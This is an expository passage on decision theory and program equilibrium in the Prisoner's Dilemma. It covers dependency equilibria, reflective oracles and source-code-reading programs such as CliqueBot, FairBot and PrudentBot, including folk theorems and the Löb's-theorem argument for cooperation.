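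Many cases fall between these two. Two programs might share most of their code, or compute the same thing with different code. To apply LDT, one has to say when two procedures count as the same and how much the output of one would change if the output of the other did, and there is no agreed way to do this. If Row's program defects, supposing that it cooperates contradicts a mathematical fact about the program, and it is unclear which other facts to change along with it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) leave functional decision theory out of their model in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, partly because they find it hard to formalise there.

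### Superrationality and dependency equilibria

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who aren't copies of each other can still reason as copies do, because if a problem has only one rational answer, all ideal reasoners will find it, just as they will all get the same answer in arithmetic. Fourny applies this reasoning to symmetric games. The players assume that exactly one strategy is rational. Since the game looks the same to both, they conclude that they will choose the same strategy, which leaves only the outcomes on the diagonal of the payoff table. They then choose the strategy with the best of these outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagonal contains mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate.

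Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, accepts the conclusion but finds this kind of argument too quick. Under the standard theory, both players also make the same choice, because both defect. The premise that their choices will match is therefore compatible with both cooperation and defection, and Hofstadter's argument needs a theory of rationality that explains why Row should compare the two matching outcomes.

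Spohn's own proposal, first published in 2003, keeps the idea of an equilibrium but lets the players regard their choices as correlated. A probability distribution over combinations of acts is a dependency equilibrium if each act that a player might choose maximizes that player's expected payoff, calculated as in EDT. This doesn't require the players to be copies of each other or the game to be symmetric.

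An act with probability zero causes a technical problem, because probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn solves this by using ever smaller positive probabilities that approach zero. Suppose that both players cooperate with probability 1 − 1/r and both defect with probability 1/r, where r is large. Column is then certain to do whatever Row does, so Row expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. As r grows, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, while the conditional probabilities stay the same. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

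It is one of many equilibria. For every probability x from 0 to 1, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x and expects a payoff of 1 + x. Column cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Row does, and with probability x/2 if she defects. These probabilities always differ by one half, which makes EDT indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If x is one half, for example, the players choose the same action with probability 3/4, which is also the threshold for near-copies. There are also unequal equilibria. In the most extreme, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Row defecting alone each have probability one third, and Row expects 2 while Column expects 1.

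In a dependency equilibrium, a player's beliefs about what the other player will do change with the act she is considering, whereas in the correlated equilibria described earlier, a player who considers ignoring her signal assumes that the other will still follow his.

In a later paper with the same main title, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Players who maximise in this way can therefore reach efficient outcomes. But every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium too, including mutual defection. Showing that players must cooperate therefore requires a further rule, such as choosing an equilibrium only if no other is better for everyone.

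### Correlation and influence

The main objection to all these arguments is that Row's decision can't change Column's choice, even if the two are correlated. Row's cooperation may be a sign that Column is cooperating, but it doesn't cause Column to cooperate, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Economists call it magical thinking to treat such a sign as a cause. Spohn put dependency equilibria aside for years because of this objection, and writes that they "seem to be causal nonsense".

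His reply uses Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The players' beliefs and desires cause their acts, and something in the past may have shaped both players' beliefs and desires. In the original story, the two prisoners committed crimes together for years before the police separated them, long enough to come to think alike. Row can therefore regard the two choices as correlated without believing that either affects the other.

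A defender of CDT may answer that a choice breaks this connection. In the standard theory of causation, we work out what an act would cause by imagining that it is set from outside, cut off from its usual causes. Row's past may have made her likely to cooperate, but that is irrelevant when she asks what would happen if she defected. Spohn and colleagues respond that players' acts do have causes, and that a theory of games can include them. Spohn suggests a model that also represents the player's whole decision situation, including her beliefs and desires. Players may then keep the connection between their situations and cooperate, or break it and defect.

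This shows that a rational player can believe in the correlation, which is consistent with CDT. Defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about whether to use the correlation when choosing. If the common cause has already settled what Column will do, Row still gets 1 more by defecting. Defenders of EDT point out that pairs who follow it predictably get higher payoffs. Defenders of CDT reply that each player in such a pair is lucky in their opponent and would have done even better by defecting. Neither side can refute the other by calculating payoffs, because they disagree about which payoffs to compare. Defenders of CDT compare the payoffs of different acts against the same opponent, while defenders of EDT compare the payoffs that typically go with each act.

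### Symmetric and asymmetric games

In a symmetric game, "doing the same thing" has a clear meaning, so the near-copy calculation needs only one number, p, and superrational players need to consider only the diagonal, where both choose the same action. Matching isn't always desirable, though. Suppose there are two doors, and both players get 3 if they choose different doors and 0 if they choose the same one. Identical reasoners do best by randomising evenly and independently, which gives them 1.5 on average.

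In an asymmetric game, "the same choice" may have no meaning. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Row wins $1 if the choices match, and Column wins $1 if they differ. Suppose the players are copies running one program, which receives the input "you are Row" in one case and "you are Column" in the other. Knowing the program's output for one role need not help predict its output for the other, so the players can't infer which outcomes are possible just from being copies.

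EDT still gives an answer once Row has a probability for each of Column's acts given each of her own. But neither the rules of the game nor the fact that the players are copies determines these probabilities, and dependency equilibria allow many different ones. In Matching Pennies, suppose each player chooses heads half the time, and the choices match with probability m whichever side either player chooses. Row's expected payoff is then m and Column's is 1 − m. Neither player can improve on this by choosing the other side, so every m from 0 to 1 gives a dependency equilibrium, including those where one player always wins. In the Ultimatum Game, according to Spohn and colleagues, every division of the money is a dependency equilibrium. LDT has a similar gap, because applying it requires an account of how one player's offer depends logically on the other's willingness to accept. Fourny's extension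 of superrationality to asymmetric games avoids the problem by dropping the idea of "the same choice", but it gives no answer in some games.

### Reflective oracles

Players who can predict each other perfectly may still fail to notice the connection between their choices. Two formal models show that whether they notice it depends on how they use their predictions.

Perfect prediction is hard to define even in Matching Pennies. If two deterministic programs could predict each other, Row's would match Column's choice and Column's would do the opposite of Row's, but no pair of choices satisfies both. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the problem by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions they couldn't settle by themselves.

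A program can query the oracle about whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The oracle always answers yes if the true probability is greater than that number and always answers no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always returned yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always returned no. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then permit a random answer.

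The oracle's answers determine how the programs behave, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers the rules permit. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a fixed point exists, meaning a set of answers that satisfies both conditions for all programs at once. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria.

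The agents follow causal decision theory (CDT). To choose between cooperating and defecting, Row's program constructs a test program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the amount by which defecting beats cooperating when payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Row's program then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and defects if the answer is yes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 3 makes d equal to 1/3 whatever Column does. The test program therefore outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so the oracle answers yes and Row defects.

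In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal decision theorist, Row, defects even if Column runs an exact copy of her program and she can predict its behaviour perfectly. When her program evaluates an act, it changes its own output in its model of the world but leaves Column's program unchanged. If two such agents use a reflective oracle to predict each other in Matching Pennies, each randomises evenly, because the oracle can answer at random only when a player is indifferent, and both players are indifferent only when both randomise evenly. In general, such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads them to play it.

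The agents must all consult the same oracle, so the oracle also determines which equilibrium they play. In Chicken, which has three Nash equilibria, the oracle's answers determine who swerves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says it is hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, though for some of these oracles a program can approach the right answers by repeatedly revising its own.

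### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' model also predict each other consistently, but they follow EDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and revises their probabilities based on what it observes. These "embedded" agents have hypotheses about whole universes, including their own behaviour, and revise the probabilities based on their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's action can therefore be evidence about other agents that may be similar to it.

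In the main example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs. Each remembers earlier rounds but cares only about the current one, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy having been drawn independently from a large pool.

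As with the mixture of copies and strangers, an agent cooperates if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is 0.1, both begin by defecting. Each round in which their moves match makes a copy more likely, because a copy is certain to match and an independent policy matches only by chance. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds of a copy are α to (1 − α)m, where m is the probability that a policy from the pool would also have defected in all k rounds. With α at 0.1, a copy becomes more likely than not once m falls below 1/9. If m halves each round, it is 1/8 after three rounds and 1/16 after four, so the agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If at least one ninth of the pool (by probability) would defect forever against a defector, the agents never switch to cooperating.

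Cooperation therefore depends on the initial probability of meeting a copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this probability should be fairly high, because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight and the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents. Someone who doesn't accept this way of assigning probabilities has no reason to expect the agents to cooperate.

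The fixed point in this model is a set of hypotheses rich enough to include the agents who reason with it. An agent's predictions can become accurate only if it starts by giving the truth some positive probability, a condition called a grain of truth. The truth includes how the other agents behave, which depends on their own hypotheses. Suppose Column's best policy is missing from Row's set of hypotheses. Adding it changes Row's predictions, and so may change Row's own best policy. That policy may then be missing from Column's set, and adding it may change Column's best policy again. Meulemans and colleagues show how to construct sets that already contain the agents' best policies, both with reflective oracles and with a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself.

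If these agents regard their own policies and the others' as independent, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed for ordinary Bayesian agents in 1993. Consistent prediction therefore doesn't produce cooperation by itself. The outcome depends on whether an agent treats its own act as evidence about what the others will do.

The difference can also disappear. In another example, an agent that considers only what its actions cause initially gives some probability to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. Every round in which the players' actions match supports this hypothesis too, and the agent ends up cooperating because it falsely believes that its action causes the other player's. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if it had defected. Embedded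 agents likewise never test their belief that the other would have defected if they had. In more general settings, where agents are also unsure of their rewards, almost any behaviour can be optimal given some beliefs that the agent never has occasion to test.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

The players' decision theory matters less when the players are designers whose programs read each other. Row's choice of program then affects what Column's program does, and CDT takes this effect into account. If Column has submitted a program that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it, then under CDT, EDT and LDT, Row should submit a program that cooperates with Column's. The equilibria in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* are also ordinary Nash equilibria between designers, although the programs receive only a measure of how similar they are.

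Row usually has to choose without knowing which program Column has submitted. Suppose she assigns probability r to a conditional cooperator like the one just described, probability c to a program that always cooperates, and the remaining probability to one that always defects. Against a conditional cooperator, she gets 2 by submitting a conditional cooperator and 1 by submitting a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, she gets 2 with the conditional cooperator and 3 with the defector. Against a program that always defects, she gets 1 either way. The conditional cooperator is therefore the better choice if r is greater than c. As long as the two designers choose independently, this calculation is the same for all three theories.

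A designer who follows CDT may have good reason to submit a program that does not. Once running, a CDT program would treat the other program's act as fixed and defect, and a conditional cooperator that read its code would defect too.

The theories disagree again if the designers are near-copies of each other. Suppose both follow CDT, and each is certain that the other will submit a program that always defects. Neither can then expect a payoff above 1, so both may submit such a program, and each will have predicted the other correctly. Under EDT, each designer treats her own choice as evidence about the other's, so a conditional cooperator looks better, because submitting one suggests that the other designer has too. If the programs can't read each other, the designers are back in the original game, and EDT favours cooperating only if their choices match with probability above 3/4.

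Timing also matters. Suppose Column's designer predicted yesterday what Row would submit by running an accurate simulation of her, then wrote a program that cooperates only if the simulated Row submitted a cooperative one. Column's program never reads Row's. Under CDT, Row treats the prediction as fixed and submits a program that defects. The simulated Row did the same, so Column's program also defects and Row gets 1. Under EDT or LDT, she submits a program that cooperates and gets 2.

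## Programs that compare source code, and the folk theorem

A program that can read its opponent's code can make cooperation stable just by checking whether that code is identical to its own, without understanding the code.

### The program game

The rules of a program game specify a base game and the programs that each player may submit. The players choose their programs simultaneously. A computer runs each program with all the programs' texts as input, and each program outputs a probability for every action in the base game. The computer then draws each player's action separately from these probabilities.

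With two players, write U₁(p₁, p₂) for player 1's expected payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every permitted program q,

and the same holds for player 2. This is the definition of Nash equilibrium, with programs as the strategies.

The rules must also cover programs that never produce an output. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids this problem by using a language without loops. Its programs can store values, compare texts, branch and choose an action, so they always finish. A player who submits a faulty program gets a very low payoff, and everyone else gets a very high one. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, limits the running time or number of steps. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but gives a player nothing if her program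 runs forever.

### How a program can refer to its own code

Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for the program's own text. Without such a term, a program may seem unable to recognise its copies, because it would have to be longer than itself to store its entire text.

Howard's solution is a program made up of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the program to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. The program uses its one quotation for both checks, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself. Howard also wrote a version in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final line to mark the end.

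Logicians get the same result with numbers. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, use a Gödel coding, which gives every text its own whole number. Consider a contract with a blank, marked x:

"Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text you get by writing x in the blank of text number x. Otherwise, defect."

Let g be the number of this template. Writing g in the blank produces a contract that refers to the result of writing g in the blank of text number g. Text number g is the template, so that result is the contract itself. The contract therefore cooperates only with exact copies of itself, although it doesn't contain its own number.

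### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the following.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, named CliqueBot for the fact that it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Deviating therefore lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

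The table shows the payoffs when the players choose between CliqueBot and the two programs that ignore their opponent.

| | CliqueBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Among these three programs, CliqueBot weakly dominates "always defect" because it earns the same against the two simple programs and more against CliqueBot. It no longer does once every program is available. If Column submits a program that cooperates only with "always defect", Row gets 3 by submitting "always defect" and 1 by submitting CliqueBot.

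Howard tested the idea in an imaginary tournament in which each player meets every other player once. With five copies of "always defect" and five of CliqueBot (which he called MIRROR), each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A small group of invaders in a population of CliqueBots would do worse than the CliqueBots and die out.

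Several people found this program independently. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, using the theory of computable functions. Howard learned of that paper just before his own went to print. Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* includes the setting and a version of the folk theorem below. In his 2004 paper, Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for any number of players.

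Howard credits Ken Binmore with the idea of games between players who can see each other's Gödel numbers, but according to LaVictoire and colleagues, Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational even when the players can read each other's code. Binmore argued in 1987 that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from her, and to exploit their mistakes. Otherwise she is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly.

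CliqueBot partly meets his requirement, since it defects against a program that always cooperates and gets 3. But it also defects against differently written programs that would have cooperated in return. Howard replaces the assumption that the players are rational with the assumption that they know each other's programs, and asks which programs do well. He doesn't claim that a rational player would cooperate. A program that defected after recognising its copy wouldn't get 3, because the copy would contain the same instruction and defect too.

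### The folk theorem

The same method works in any finite game and can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least their minmax payoff. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known among them before anyone published it. Players in a repeated game punish a deviation in later rounds, whereas programs punish it in the only round, because they read each other's source code before they act.

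To build an equilibrium with given payoffs, the players can proceed as follows.

1. They agree on a target, which is a mixed strategy for each player. The target must give each player at least their minmax payoff.
2. For each player, they find strategies with which the others can hold that player to the minmax payoff.
3. They write one program that contains the target and all these punishments, and every player submits it. The program checks which player it is acting for, so the same text can play different parts.
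4. The program compares every other player's text with its own. If all the texts match, it plays its part of the target. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

If everyone submits this program, they play the target. If one player submits a different text, the others punish that player, who gets at most the minmax payoff. The target gives each player at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone.

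The other half of the theorem is that no program equilibrium gives a player less than her minmax payoff. Peters and Szentes point out that Tennenholtz's written proof doesn't cover this half, but it is easy to prove for his language, in which programs can check only whether texts are identical. The other players' programs respond in the same way to every text that is different from everyone else's, so a player can submit such a text that plays a best response and get at least her minmax payoff.

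In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the target has player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p, and player 2's is 1 + 2p − q. Both minmax payoffs are 1, so the target is an equilibrium outcome if p ≤ 2q and q ≤ 2p, meaning that neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

In an example at the edge of this range, player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always cooperates. Both submit the following program.

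```
if the other player's code ≠ my code:
    defect
else if I am player 1:
    cooperate with probability 1/2, otherwise defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Half the time both players get 2, and half the time player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0, so player 1 averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 1. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's program defects, and player 2 still gets at most 1. This is therefore an equilibrium, although all the gains from cooperation go to player 1.

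Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If Column submits "always defect", no program gives Row more than 1. More generally, every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the program game, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and the proof assumes they have agreed on one text in advance.

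### Correlated play

Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so the players cannot take turns or act on a shared coin toss. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared coin would not make any new payoffs possible, because independent randomising can already produce every average of the four pairs of payoffs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a game in which a shared coin does make new payoffs possible.

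| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. If they tossed a coin to decide who fights and who gives way, each would get 5 on average. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both give way, so the highest equal payoff is 3⅛ each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

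Kalai and colleagues show how the players can create the coin toss themselves. Each player uses a "commitment device", which chooses that player's action based on the other player's device. In their construction, each player submits the name of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the players name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Under the plan for this game, if the result is below 0.5, player 1 fights and player 2 gives way. Otherwise, they swap roles.

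If either player picks a number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other picks, so neither player can influence the lottery. If the players name different plans, both devices fall back to fighting. A player who deviates therefore gets at most 2 instead of 5.

Kalai and colleagues use this method to prove a complete folk theorem for two players. For every finite game, there is a single set of devices whose equilibria give all the payoffs that meet the minmax condition, including those that require correlated play. Each player can also play the base game without a commitment, and the other's device then can't react to the action she picks.

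The proof relies on devices being unable to read the other player's number before choosing their own, since a device that could do so would win the lottery every time. The rules exclude such devices by making each player's number part of what that player submits. In a program game, a program that computed its number from the opponent's text would differ from the agreed program, so the opponent's program could detect the deviation and punish it.

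According to Fortnow, Tennenholtz's model would also allow correlated play if the designers could choose their programs at random, as the players in Kalai and colleagues' model choose their devices.

### A cost for computation time

Fortnow allows any computer program, including ones with loops, but reduces a player's payoff for every step their program takes. If the program takes t steps and the base game gives the player u, they receive δᵗ × u, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹². A player whose program never answers gets zero. If only one program answers, its player gets the best payoff their action could have earned, reduced for running time.

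Two CliqueBots still form an equilibrium if comparing their texts doesn't take too long. If the comparison takes t steps, each player gets 2δᵗ, while a deviator gets at most 1, so cooperation is worthwhile as long as δᵗ is above one half. With Fortnow's value of δ, the comparison can take almost 700 billion steps.

The time spent comparing programs does upset the equilibrium with payoffs of 2.5 and 1. Player 2 gets only the minmax payoff of 1 in the base game, and the comparison time reduces it further. Player 2 would do better with a program that defects at once without reading anything, which would still get 1 and avoid that reduction. The target must give player 2 slightly more than 1. Fortnow's folk theorem therefore guarantees only payoffs arbitrarily close to the target, and it requires that the game allow each player more than the payoff they receive when punished.

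The programs in Fortnow's proof can punish more precisely than Tennenholtz's. Each program first checks whether the opponent's text is the expected one. If it isn't, the program runs the opponent's program to see what it will do, then chooses the action that is worst for that opponent. If the opponent's program tries to do the same in return, neither program ever stops, and the deviator gets nothing. Programs that follow the agreement never run each other, because they compare texts first and find a match.

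This makes a difference in Matching Pennies, the $1 game in which Row wants the choices to match and Column wants them to differ. In the ordinary game, either player can guarantee an average of 50 cents by choosing heads or tails at random. In Fortnow's model, a player can choose a program at random, but the program itself can't randomise, so a punisher can run it, see its choice, and leave the deviator with nothing. Row can therefore win about 90% of the time in some equilibria (for δ close enough to 1), because Column would never win after deviating.

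Fortnow also describes a game with no Nash equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number. The higher number wins $100, and if they tie, they split it. Whatever number one player names, the other can win by naming a larger one. If the players submit programs instead, both can submit a program that names 1 when its opponent is the same program, and otherwise runs the opponent and names the next number up. Each player then gets almost $50, and a player who deviates gets nothing.

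### Same behaviour, different text

CliqueBot defects if the other program's text differs even slightly from its own. Suppose Column's designer copies CliqueBot but adds a space in one line. The extra space doesn't change how the program works, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2. The same happens if one designer writes the program in another programming language.

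Howard noticed this problem in his own version. If all ten players in his tournament submit the same CliqueBot, each scores 18. If five of them add a space to their program, each player scores 13, the same as a CliqueBot scored when the other five players always defected. LaVictoire and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would be close to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

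Simple repairs help only with the differences that someone has anticipated. A program could ignore spaces, but would still fail to recognise a copy with renamed variables. It could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its designer would have to know their texts and be sure that they would cooperate in return. Howard suggests comparing only the part of each program that it uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ in everything else. But a dishonest designer could include the right part and never use it, so checking would require analysing the program's behaviour to find which part it actually runs.

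Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, therefore consider a program that cooperates if its opponent behaves the same way it does, however the opponent is written. Because no algorithm can always determine whether two programs behave the same way, they replace ordinary programs with a simpler kind of strategy, in which each player states a condition for taking an action, and the condition can refer to what the players do. They call an outcome coherent if every action in it agrees with the conditions. The table gives examples for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player defects if their condition for cooperating is false.

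| Row cooperates if | Column cooperates if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | Row cooperates | both cooperate |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Column cooperates | Row defects | none |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | all four |

In a coherent outcome, a player who cooperates only if the other does never cooperates alone. Rewording the condition without changing its meaning has no effect, so this approach avoids CliqueBot's problem with spaces. But the strategies don't determine the payoffs if there are several coherent outcomes or none. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the approach therefore doesn't provide an algorithm that a player could run.

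Peters and Szentes use contracts in place of programs. One of their examples is a state that exempts residents of other states from its income tax if those states have a "reciprocal agreement", which means a law of the same kind. Each contract is a formula of arithmetic that determines the player's permitted actions from the Gödel numbers of the contracts. Such a formula can be true or false even if no computer could determine which, so every contract has a definite meaning and the problem of programs that never halt doesn't arise. A contract can also require the other contract to have a certain effect without requiring particular wording. But it may be impossible for the players or a judge to work out what a contract requires.

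In the published version, Peters and Szentes (2012) prove a folk theorem for players who know each other's payoffs. If the players have private information, the contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central organiser could.

### Tests for a better program

These difficulties suggest three tests for a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma.

- **It is never exploited.** It never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. LaVictoire and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.
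- **It treats programs that behave alike in the same way.** Its choice doesn't depend on spaces, variable names or the programming language.
- **It always halts.** It reaches a decision against every opponent.

CliqueBot passes the first and third tests but fails the second. A natural way to respond to behaviour is to run the opponent and copy the result, but a program that does this fails the third test when it meets itself, because each copy waits for the other to finish.

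Only programs that always defect pass all three tests against every opponent. To see why, suppose that a program X passes the second and third tests. Let N be a program that runs forever without answering, and suppose that X treats some program Y differently from N. For any computation, one can write a program Z that first carries it out and then does whatever Y would do. Z behaves like Y if the computation stops and like N if it never does, so one could find out whether it stops by giving Z to X and seeing what X does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every computation. So X must treat every program in the same way as N, and if it is never exploited, it must always defect.

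A cooperative program therefore has to relax at least one of the tests. It can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it will fail to recognise some cooperative opponents whose behaviour is hard to prove. Or it can simulate its opponent and occasionally cooperate without checking, which lets the simulations end but exposes it to a small risk of exploitation.

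## Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

A program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate avoids CliqueBot's problem with spaces and variable names, because the proof is about what the opponent does. If the proof system proves only true statements, the program is never exploited. A difficulty arises when two of these programs meet, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will.

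### Provability in arithmetic

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check any such proof, and it can search for one by checking every possible text in turn.

Most programs in this literature look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. PA has no terms for programs, but the Gödel coding of texts described earlier turns "program X cooperates when it reads program Y" into a statement about numbers. Proofs are texts too, so the coding does the same for "PA proves φ", which is written □φ. PA can therefore prove statements about what PA proves. The arguments below need only three facts about □.

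1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can carry out.
2. PA proves that if "φ implies ψ" and φ are both provable, then ψ is provable.
3. PA proves that if φ is provable, then □φ is provable. This is the first fact, stated inside PA.

If PA is consistent, it can't prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, even though this means only that φ is true if PA proves it. For example, when φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In 1955 Martin Löb found exactly when PA does prove □φ → φ.

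**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a statement H that asserts its own provability. It isn't obvious whether H is true, because it is true if it is provable and false if it is not. PA proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The technique that lets a program refer to its own code also gives a statement L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following steps.

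1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. By the third fact, □L is also provable.
3. From these two, φ is provable. So □L → □φ.
4. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
5. This is what L asserts, so PA has now proved L.
6. By the first fact, PA proves □L. Together with line 4, this proves φ.

### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study the following program.

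```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is never exploited, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. The proof is clearer with two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following lines.

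1. □A → B, and □B → A. Both follow from the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates with it, and the reverse.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate also gives a proof about each one.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore cooperate, and each player gets 2. This is a program equilibrium. If one player submits a different program, the other player's FairBot either defects, which leaves the deviator with at most 1, or cooperates because the new program cooperates, which still gives the deviator 2.

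FairBot searches through texts for a proof instead of running the other program. This avoids an endless regress in which FairBot₁ must prove that FairBot₂ will find a proof that FairBot₁ will find a proof, and so on. The proof it needs is finite, and none of its lines reconstructs either program's search. The argument uses only the fact that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

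The result is also surprising because mutual defection seems equally consistent with the code. If no proof of cooperation existed, both FairBots would defect, as their rules require. Barasz and colleagues explain that the programs cooperate because cooperation requires a proof, while defection is the default. If defection required a proof instead, the same argument would lead them to defect.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different systems. One may use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. It is enough for the two systems to share a part in which the five lines can be proved.

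As defined, though, FairBot is not a runnable program. If there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, the search never ends, so FairBot never defects. Barasz and colleagues treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is either true or false of each opponent, and rely on versions with limited searches for a working program.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it can easily prove that the program will cooperate. FairBot gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, much as Binmore thought that a rational player should exploit an opponent's mistakes. To fix it, they propose a program with a second condition for cooperating.

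```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against a program
                        that always defects":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes programs that always cooperate, so PrudentBot defects against such a program and gets 3. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both meet the condition.

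The first condition ensures that PrudentBot is never exploited, for the same reason as FairBot. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

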